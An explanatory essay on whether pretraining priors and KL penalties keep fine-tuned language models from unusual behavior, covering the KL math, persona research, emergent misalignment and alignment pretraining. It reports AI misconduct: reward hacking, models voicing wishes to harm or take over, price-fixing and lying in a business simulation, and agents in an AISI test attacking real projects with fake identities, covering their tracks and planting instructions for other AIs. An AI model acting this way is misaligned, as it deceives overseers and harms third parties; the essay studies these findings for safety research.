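# Pretraining priors and KL regularization as brakes on unusual AI behavior

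## Why would a model's starting point hold back strange behavior?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. During pretraining, it learns to predict a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. During fine-tuning, developers adjust the model to follow instructions or solve problems, often adding a KL penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier version of itself. Some researchers argue that certain failures are unlikely because a model that began by imitating human writers, and has not moved far since, should seldom produce unusual behavior. Here, unusual behavior means behavior that the people who wrote the training text would almost never show in the same situation. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives.

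### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 comes up one time in a hundred. Pretraining sets these probabilities to match the training text, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model. Researchers also call a model a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A chatbot's actions are the words it writes, and when the model is used as an agent, some of those words are commands that a computer carries out. A model's prior for a given stage of training is the set of probabilities it has before that stage.

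Fine-tuning often begins with more imitation, this time of example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that scored better than the rest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of several answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is a checker such as an answer key or a suite of software tests.

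Either grader's scores can differ from what its designers wanted. For example, a program can pass a test suite by recognizing the tests and printing the expected outputs. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended thing. The more thoroughly a training process searches for high scores, the more likely it seems to find such gaps. In an extreme case from a well-known thought experiment, someone whose aged mother is trapped in a burning building has a device that brings about any outcome its owner specifies. The owner asks for her to be out of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear. This meets the request in a way the owner never thought to rule out. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on controlling powerful AI, describes a related fear that training will leave AI systems with a tangle of inhuman drives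 that happened to score well, and that these will lead to bad outcomes once the systems are stronger or their circumstances change.

### Measuring drift

The argument for the starting point as a brake needs a measure of how far a model has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

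The KL divergence of P from Q compares the probabilities that the two distributions give each outcome. It is the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, averaged over all outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability under P. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, and the divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

Suppose a model facing the fire has two options, the front door and the explosion. The reference policy, the fixed model from which drift is measured, chooses the door 99 percent of the time and the explosion 1 percent. After training, the new policy chooses each half the time. Its divergence from the reference is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. A policy that always chose the explosion would have a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.61 nats. Swapping the two distributions in the formula changes the fifty-fifty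 policy's result from 1.61 to 0.64 nats. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore calls "KL distance" a colloquial term, because a true distance would be the same in both directions.

RLHF normally puts the new policy first. This direction, as Lambert explains, gives a large penalty when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference put little. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the resulting reward for a reply y to a prompt x as

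R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where r is the score from the reward model, π the policy in training, ρ the reference policy and β a coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, when the policy has reached fifty-fifty, each explosion costs 3.9β of reward, and each exit by the door earns a bonus of 0.7β because the policy now uses the door less often than the reference did. For an explosion to pay, its score has to beat that of the door by more than the difference. Real systems never add up all possible replies. They sample one, compare the log-probabilities that the two models give to its tokens, and charge the difference token by token, while the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end.

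### The argument in three premises

Put together, the case for the brake runs as follows.

1. The base model behaves like the people whose writing it learned from. Where almost nobody would blow up a building, it gives that action very little probability.
2. Fine-tuning leaves the model near the base model, either because a KL penalty charges for departures or because RL tends to learn through small changes anyway.
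3. A model near the base model rarely does what the base model almost never does.

Exotic solutions therefore stay improbable, even when optimization is strong and the reward would favor them.

The first premise depends on how human-like a pretrained model is, and it helps safety only if human-like behavior is safe, since people also lie and cheat, and write about characters who do worse. Testing the second means finding out why RL stays near the base model when nothing forces it to, and measuring how far models move when training runs longer and developers drop the KL penalty. There is some evidence of a pull toward the starting point. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues on "alignment elasticity", the finding that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining. The third premise is less certain than it looks, because "near" refers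 to an average over many outputs and "rarely" to particular ones. Testing it means asking how tightly a KL penalty limits a single rare behavior, whether a model can act strangely while diverging little, and whether a strategy that starts out rare can become dominant during training.

The conclusion also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that an unusual solution is less probable than it would be if the same reward had shaped a model that wasn't first trained on human text. This is hard to deny, because the penalized objective weights every reply by its probability under the reference model. The strong version is that the probability is low enough to ignore, which has to be shown with numbers. A model that does something disastrous once in a million replies will do it about a thousand times in a billion, and RL raises the probability of whatever scores well. Much of the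 disagreement about the brake comes from some people defending the weak version while others attack the strong one.

### What engineers wanted from the penalty

The KL penalty predates chatbots built on large language models and was developed for more ordinary problems. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied the idea to small networks that generated melodies and molecules. They first trained a network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. Its tunes were dull, and 63 percent of the notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. They then rewarded the network for obeying rules of music theory, while a frozen copy of the original served as the prior. The repetition almost disappeared. A comparison network trained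 on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy gave its notes about the same probability as random choices among the 38 available actions. The networks with a prior kept more of what they had learned from real songs.

The method worked less well for molecules. Jaques and colleagues rewarded strings of chemical notation for describing valid, drug-like compounds that would be easy to make, and saw that the model could exploit this reward by producing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, or long chains of carbon. They added explicit penalties against both, but the tuned model still tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules. This was partly because carbon was already highly probable under the distribution the model had learned from data, and a prior doesn't hold a model back from a shortcut that is already likely under it.

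Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, using human judges. Their labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model was trained on those choices, and RL tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to score well. The penalty kept the output varied and kept the policy within the range where the reward model was accurate. On tasks that asked for a particular style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labelers had not been asked to judge. Without the penalty, the model wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty kept the text readable while still letting the model move considerably away from the original. For cheerful continuations of 24 tokens, the team adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10 nats, so a typical continuation was about 22,000 times more likely under the tuned model than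 under the original.

Two episodes from that work bear on the safety argument. In one, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model pursued the lowest-rated text while staying close to natural language. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". In the other, the penalty worked as intended. Models trained with RL to summarize news articles copied whole sentences from the article 98 percent of the time, and labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 84 percent of comparisons. The researchers suspected that labelers rewarded copying because it is quick to check. Both outcomes were fluent, and people often copy text. The penalty kept the language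 natural in each case, but it did not measure whether the goal was right.

By 2022 the KL penalty was part of a standard recipe. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by labelers, trained a reward model on labelers' rankings of its answers, and then ran RL with a KL penalty on each token to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The team also mixed pretraining text into the RL stage because RLHF had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

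The penalty in InstructGPT measured drift from the model already trained on demonstrations, not from the base model. This is still common. According to Lambert, the reference is most often an instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint. A small penalty is therefore weak evidence for the second premise, because it leaves out the distance between the base model and the reference. If each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference, the total drift from the base model can also grow while each measurement stays small.

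The reasons for the penalty have changed little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, introduces it by warning that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert lists the symptoms of over-optimization as repeated text, sudden changes of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an extremely wrong answer. These are failures of text, so using the penalty against exotic plans extends it to a problem nobody had tuned it for.

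### How strongly people make the case

The extension came up as an open question on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate over AI risk. Solutions like the exploding building seemed common among the game-playing systems of the 2010s and uncommon among language models, and the question was whether scale, imitation of people or newer training objectives explained the difference. The case for the objectives is that newer ones limit how far training moves the policy. REINFORCE (1992) simply made rewarded actions more likely. Trust Region Policy Optimization (2015) allowed each update to move the policy only a limited KL divergence, and Proximal Policy Optimization (2017) got a similar effect with less computation by clipping the change in probability. Group Relative Policy Optimization (2024) scores each attempt against the average of its group and adds a KL penalty toward a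 reference model. A system that learns in such small steps, from actions it has already tried, should need some success with similar strategies before it adopts the explosion, even if the explosion would score well.

This is the weak claim, and its proponents on the forum acknowledged that a lower propensity is not zero. They also saw that the objectives limit change in the probabilities of actions rather than in outcomes, which are what one would like to limit. A small change in what a model types can make a large difference to what happens. Another participant doubted that the KL term does much beyond the level of the sentence. They thought it keeps the model from producing gibberish but leaves it free to write long, fluent paragraphs that end in a blatant reward hack. The sign error at OpenAI supports that doubt. The historical case has a further gap, since a cap on each update restrains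 only the speed of change. Many small steps in one direction can take a policy a long way, and only a penalty tied to a fixed reference counteracts the accumulated change.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose went much further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope had recently won a $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for a critique of the idea that AI will suddenly grow more capable and diverge from human values. Pope and Belrose's case goes beyond the KL argument. They stressed that developers can inspect and modify every part of a neural network, control everything it sees and repeat experiments on it at will. They also argued that if a network had circuitry for a secret murder plot, gradient descent, the procedure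 that adjusts its internal numbers during training, would dismantle that circuitry and reuse it for the training task. These points and the KL argument don't depend on each other.

The physicist-turned-AI-researcher's reply most relevant here came from Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Byrnes accepted much of the second premise, writing that most of a language model's behavioral inclinations come from pretraining and that RLHF is "just a fine-tuning step". Byrnes found many of the optimistic claims plausible if future AI systems learn the way current language models do, but found many pessimistic claims plausible too. Byrnes objected to that assumption because other designs learn mainly from reward and keep changing their own weights as they work, and the properties of language models are not evidence about those designs. A person can harbor a secret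 desire for years without the brain's learning process erasing it, so the claim about murder plots cannot hold for every kind of learner. Byrnes added that an easy technical solution would not be enough, because some people will deliberately build AI that pursues goals by any available means.

Belrose replied that the argument applies beyond language models, to any system that developers align by optimizing its internals directly. That may preserve the essay's case for control, but it can't show that a model's starting point holds back strange behavior, because that requires a starting point made from human behavior. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* also disputes the case for control. It grants that access to a network's weights is a reason for hope, but argues that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them, and that research into that gap is slow.

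A later exchange in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) concerns what happens to the prior over a very long run. The skeptic imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and asking them to invent new sciences without human help. The models would have to keep updating their weights, and something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. The skeptic argues that any standard reliable enough for that job amounts to an objective function, and that as the updates accumulate, the niceness from pretraining "gets diluted away". A more hopeful participant replies that models can pursue subgoals in line with their existing values and can notice when success at a subgoal departs from those values. This participant thinks that with training for good character before and during the process, the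 result is more than 50 percent likely to be "nice AIs", but is more nervous about the same argument for superintelligence.

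## How human-like is a pretrained model, and is human-like safe?

The argument's first premise is that a base model behaves like the people whose writing it learned from. But people also write about people unlike themselves. A novelist who would never poison anyone can write a convincing poisoner, and a model that learns to continue the novel has to predict what the poisoner does next. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to imitate many different characters, and its behavior depends partly on which one it is imitating.

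### One character out of many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed this old idea into an account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. By persona they mean a character that a language model has learned to simulate, whether it comes from a real person, a novel or a film about robots. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining, then refines one persona, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in a chat. On this account, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

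The account also predicts the effects of training. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the reply in a training example to its prompt, and they expect training on it to make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning works like updating on evidence. Suppose a model assigns a 99 percent probability that a careful programmer wrote some code and a 1 percent probability that a saboteur did. If saboteurs leave a security hole in half their programs and careful programmers in one in a thousand, a single program with a hole raises the probability of a saboteur to about 83 percent.

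This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, which makes sense if writing such code on request is not evidence of malice. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as though it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38.

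A critic of the essay objected that its account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the account would also have seemed correct if the models had stayed pleasant. Adding careless programmers to the example above supports this objection. If they make up 20 percent of authors and leave security holes half the time, the same program raises the probability of a saboteur to only about 5 percent. The reply was that the training examples look deliberate, since roughly a sixth of them loosen a file's permissions without being asked, and that the bird names could hardly have pointed to the present day. The critic still thought carelessness was common enough to explain the code, but conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss. A prediction published before the experiment would be stronger evidence than either argument.

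### Looking for the characters inside the network

Researchers can also look for the characters in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

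The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large number of features, many of which respond to one recognizable kind of content. Theirs had learned 2.1 million features from activations on pretraining text. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen after the harmful training, and steered the model with each one by adding it to the activations while the model wrote. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

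The same thing happened with RL. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers in one field, and it became misaligned in others. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suspected that training had drawn on a character already present in the model. In some chains of thought, the model described itself as having a "bad boy persona". The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had never had safety training. Safety training made no such difference in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The team guessed that the starting model matters more when a model learns from its own attempts. If so, a prior can speed up bad behavior under RL as well as slow it down.

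Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four openly available models. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. The team also searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and a good deal of mockery.

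Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that had also become incoherent about a third of the time. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages brought the rate to about 10 percent in two Gemma models, with far fewer incoherent answers. Questions and answers made from random pages had a weaker effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant, although they can't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing was responsible. Because the models' real pretraining data is secret, the researchers searched web pages as a substitute, so they can show what the features respond to but can't prove where the features came from.

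Researchers also risk reading too much into features found in models that have already gone wrong, because the harmful training might have created those features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing them with random directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training instead damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and consistent. It proposes training a model on harmful data while holding its other personas in place, to see whether the Assistant still turns bad. Such a collapse would count against the first premise more than a switch to a familiar villain would, because a model that mixes up its characters need not behave like any of them.

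As further evidence, Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Prompts, examples and fine-tuning all shift a model along the same directions. The evil direction breaks down into smaller features for things like insults and psychological manipulation, and these features also activate on pretraining text.

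*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence about the Assistant itself. Lu and colleagues had three models answer the same 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. These averages varied most along a line with bards and leviathans toward one end and evaluators and consultants toward the other. The models' default character was close to the evaluator and consultant end. They defined the Assistant axis as the difference between this default and the average role.

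They then took the axis from two fine-tuned models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which had never learned to be assistants. When the base models completed sentences such as "My job is to", steering toward the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious calling. The Assistant therefore seems to be built largely out of helpful human characters. The test shows that the axis already means something in a base model, but not that a base model would move to the Assistant end without steering.

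In simulated conversations, the models stayed in the Assistant character while helping with code, but drifted away from it when users were emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. Strong steering away from the Assistant often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. When they stopped the activations from moving too far along the axis, harmful answers to prompts that tried to change the model's persona fell by nearly 60 percent, with no loss of ability on their tests. This suggests that a limit on drift can help when it measures distance from a particular safe character, whereas a KL penalty measures distance from the full range of what the reference policy might write.

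### How much do personas explain?

Language models also do things that people usually wouldn't. They have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized and changed its answer. Researchers have also used automated search to find strings of apparent gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests.

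Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novel whose author doesn't know the boiling point of water. A scientist in the book may get it wrong because the author does, even though the character is still meant to be a scientist. Likewise, a model may be simulating a human-like Assistant badly. This is plausible for miscounted letters, but it makes the account harder to refute, since almost any strange output could be a bad simulation. It is also less reassuring than it might seem, because the brake is supposed to make strange behavior rare, and a badly simulated person with access to a computer can do strange things whatever the intended character.

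More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether anything besides the personas pursues goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the "operating system" view holds that the model runs a simulation and has no aims of its own, so all the planning belongs to the characters, above all the Assistant. At the other end, the "shoggoth" view holds that the model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and may one day take it off. If that view is right, researchers can't learn what the model will do by studying the Assistant.

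An intermediate possibility is that post-training teaches a model a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is telling the truth and Alice is never asked, but the system as a whole deceives its users. Each reply would look like something a person might write, so a reviewer who checked replies one by one could miss the pattern.

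A model may also be telling a story in which the Assistant starts out helpful and is corrupted later. The Assistant would have no plan to turn bad, so examining its current character might reveal nothing wrong.

An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against the simplest form of the operating system view. Marks and colleagues gave the model the start of a user's message promising to flip a coin. If the coin lands heads, the model will calculate a probability for two dice, and if it lands tails, the model will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Pure text prediction would not favor the result the Assistant would like, and the model was writing the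 user's words rather than the Assistant's. The researchers suggest that the model itself may have acquired preferences, that the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters it writes, or that it may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would wish.

Other observations count against a strong shoggoth. Outside the chat format, fine-tuned models mostly write like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a code file and wrote the rest of the file. A shoggoth with its own goals might reveal them in such outputs. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 percent of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. But a few new features could still matter a great deal.

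Marks and colleagues give two reasons why personas might explain most of what an assistant does. First, post-training may teach the model little that is new and mainly bring out abilities it already has, though the evidence they cite for this is mixed. Second, pretraining has already produced machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, and a helpful, knowledgeable person could show most of the behavior that post-training is meant to produce. Adapting this machinery should be easier than building a separate planner, much as evolution turned one ancestral forelimb into both wings and flippers.

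Neither reason is guaranteed to hold if RL increases greatly. Networks that started with random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go from RL alone, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behavior doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would create opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. They think training models for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data, could do the same. They hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it plausibly will.

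Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, singled out this question as especially important. In the scenario, developers eventually spend more computing power on training agents than on pretraining, and this gradually distorts the Assistant. The meaning of "honest" shifts until honesty no longer gets in the way of finishing tasks, and gathering resources changes from a means into a goal. Asked whether these goals belonged to the Assistant or to the underlying model, Kokotajlo chose the Assistant, but thought the distinction would be breaking down by then. Even without an alien mind hidden behind it, the Assistant could change gradually until it resembled nobody in the pretraining text. The first premise would then have been true when training began, but we could infer little from it about the resulting model.

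### Unusual and unsafe are different things

Marks and colleagues expect that if personas do explain most behavior, dangerous behavior will "look familiar to humans" and arise from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. They think this would make models easier to inspect, because inspectors can look for signs of deception or resentment but wouldn't know how to look for a drive no human has ever had. Their prediction doesn't cover how much dangerous behavior there will be.

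On the Assistant axis, the roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the default Assistant, but a model that has just played a demon gives more harmful answers. In a simulation closer to ordinary work, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximize profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. Businesspeople have done both, and reporters, prosecutors and novelists have written about it, so neither is improbable under the prior.

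Some unusual behavior is also desirable. Developers may want an AI system to be comfortable with being switched off, to work sensibly alongside thousands of copies of itself, and not to mind losing its memory after each conversation. Few people or fictional characters are like this, so a pull toward the training text makes these traits harder to produce. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about characters with these traits to the training text.

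What counts as usual for an AI system is also hard to say, because none of the people who wrote the training text were AI assistants. The closest material in the text is fiction and argument about AI, much of it alarming. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this by starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal and letting the model finish the sentence. The model gave its goal as making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. They think it extremely unlikely that any of the model's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. Human writers don't have this goal themselves, but many have attributed it to machines, so it can be probable under the prior when the character is an AI.

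In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues measured how much such writing matters. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most of the discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written stories, articles and other documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's, and these documents made up about 1 percent of the total text.

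The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios that each had two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered some of these situations but not others.

| What the base model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
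|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AI behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good AI behavior | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations that the added documents had not described. A model that picked at random would score 50 percent, so the 45 percent figure may reflect poor understanding as much as a leaning toward misconduct. Either explanation has much the same effect on the KL brake. If the base model picks the misaligned action 45 percent of the time on a question, a policy that always picks it has a KL divergence of only 0.8 nats from the base model. If the base model picks it 9 percent of the time, the divergence is 2.4 nats. Changing the pretraining text can therefore triple the KL penalty on the same bad policy, even with an unchanged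 penalty coefficient.

The benefit lasted through further training. After supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred answers, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about good AI systems chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers got most of the gain even when they added the good examples only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, so a developer could try this on an existing model. On average, the extra material lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

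Surprisingly, the model pretrained on text about bad AI systems behaved better after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text, possibly because it had a clearer representation of the conduct that post-training was discouraging. It was also surprising that better pretraining data didn't protect models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues didn't test RL with verifiable rewards, and their models chose between two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent over many steps. Their results show that developers can improve a prior, but not how much of the improvement would remain after the kind of training that worries Kokotajlo.

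### A pull in both directions

The pull back toward pretraining, which Tice and colleagues cite as a reason to take priors seriously, raises the same problem. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, called it elasticity and compared it to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less when the pair is pulled. In their theory, the size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness. When a small amount of new training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the safety training data, the new training damages the fit to the safety data about a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

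Their first experiment tested whether models resist leaving their starting point. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies along the way, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training backward, toward an earlier copy, was easier in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. In one comparison, the training loss, which measures the remaining error, was 0.159 going backward and 0.202 going forward. In another, it was 0.1719 going backward and 0.1721 going forward.

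A second experiment tested how quickly training on unsafe answers undoes safety training. The team trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers started out safest, but their safety declined fastest before leveling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast drop as a return toward the pretraining distribution. But the second round of training used unsafe answers, so part of the drop could be the models learning from those answers. The experiments all used supervised fine-tuning on models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about RL on much larger ones.

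Work on emergent misalignment suggests that models are not pulled only toward their pretrained behavior. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then removed almost all of the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it had nothing to do with code. Light training can evidently move a model back toward the Assistant as easily as away from it, as we would expect if the model can easily adopt any of several characters.

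Where elasticity holds, the pull back toward the pretraining distribution might keep a model from settling on a bizarre plan. It also weakens safety training, because that distribution includes text by people who lie, threaten and give dangerous advice.

### Human or alien: the July 2026 test

These ideas can be compared with a case of serious misconduct by AI agents, which occurred in July 2026 during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol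 took the other two.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

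Fake identities, pressure on a gatekeeper and a cover-up are all familiar from human fraud, and a model could have learned them all from text. Some details have less precedent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. An agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and obey them. Even these resemble human behavior, such as leaving notes for accomplices, adapted to a world with other AI agents.

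The mismatch between the methods and the situation looks least human. A security professional stuck on a practice exercise would almost never attack a stranger's software project to finish it. The behavior was therefore unusual by human standards, even though each step was something people do. A persona account could explain it as the model switching from the Assistant persona to that of a criminal hacker. It could equally result from training that rewards agents for finishing tasks and makes them too persistent. AISI leans toward persistence. The agent kept looking for a way through a hard task, and in some runs the institute had misconfigured the prompt so that the task seemed impossible without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

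AISI could not establish when the agent understood its targets were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. In separate incidents that Anthropic described, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Attacking an imaginary company is normal for a character in a hacking exercise, so a model that wrongly believes it is in one can stay well within its prior and still attack a real company.

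## How much does a KL penalty limit a rare behavior?

Suppose a reference policy cheats on its software tests once in a million attempts. The case for a KL penalty as a brake depends on how often the policy will cheat after RL with that penalty. We can calculate this rate exactly if training has fully optimized the policy. The rate depends on the strength of the penalty, but it can depend much more on how often the model can pass the tests honestly.

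### The best policy under a penalty

As before, π is the policy in training, ρ the reference policy, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, with y standing for a whole reply, training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

Without the second term, the best policy would always give the reply with the highest score. With it, the best policy is

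π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each reply's new probability is proportional to its reference probability ρ(y) times exp(r(y)/β), a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(y). Dividing by Z, the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The proof, which Lambert also sets out, is short. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives r(y) = β ln [π\*(y)/ρ(y)] + β ln Z. When we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the terms containing ρ cancel and leave

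J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π equals π\*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. The base model is the prior and exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. Before rescaling, one point of reward multiplies a reply's probability by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 72 billion when β is 0.04.

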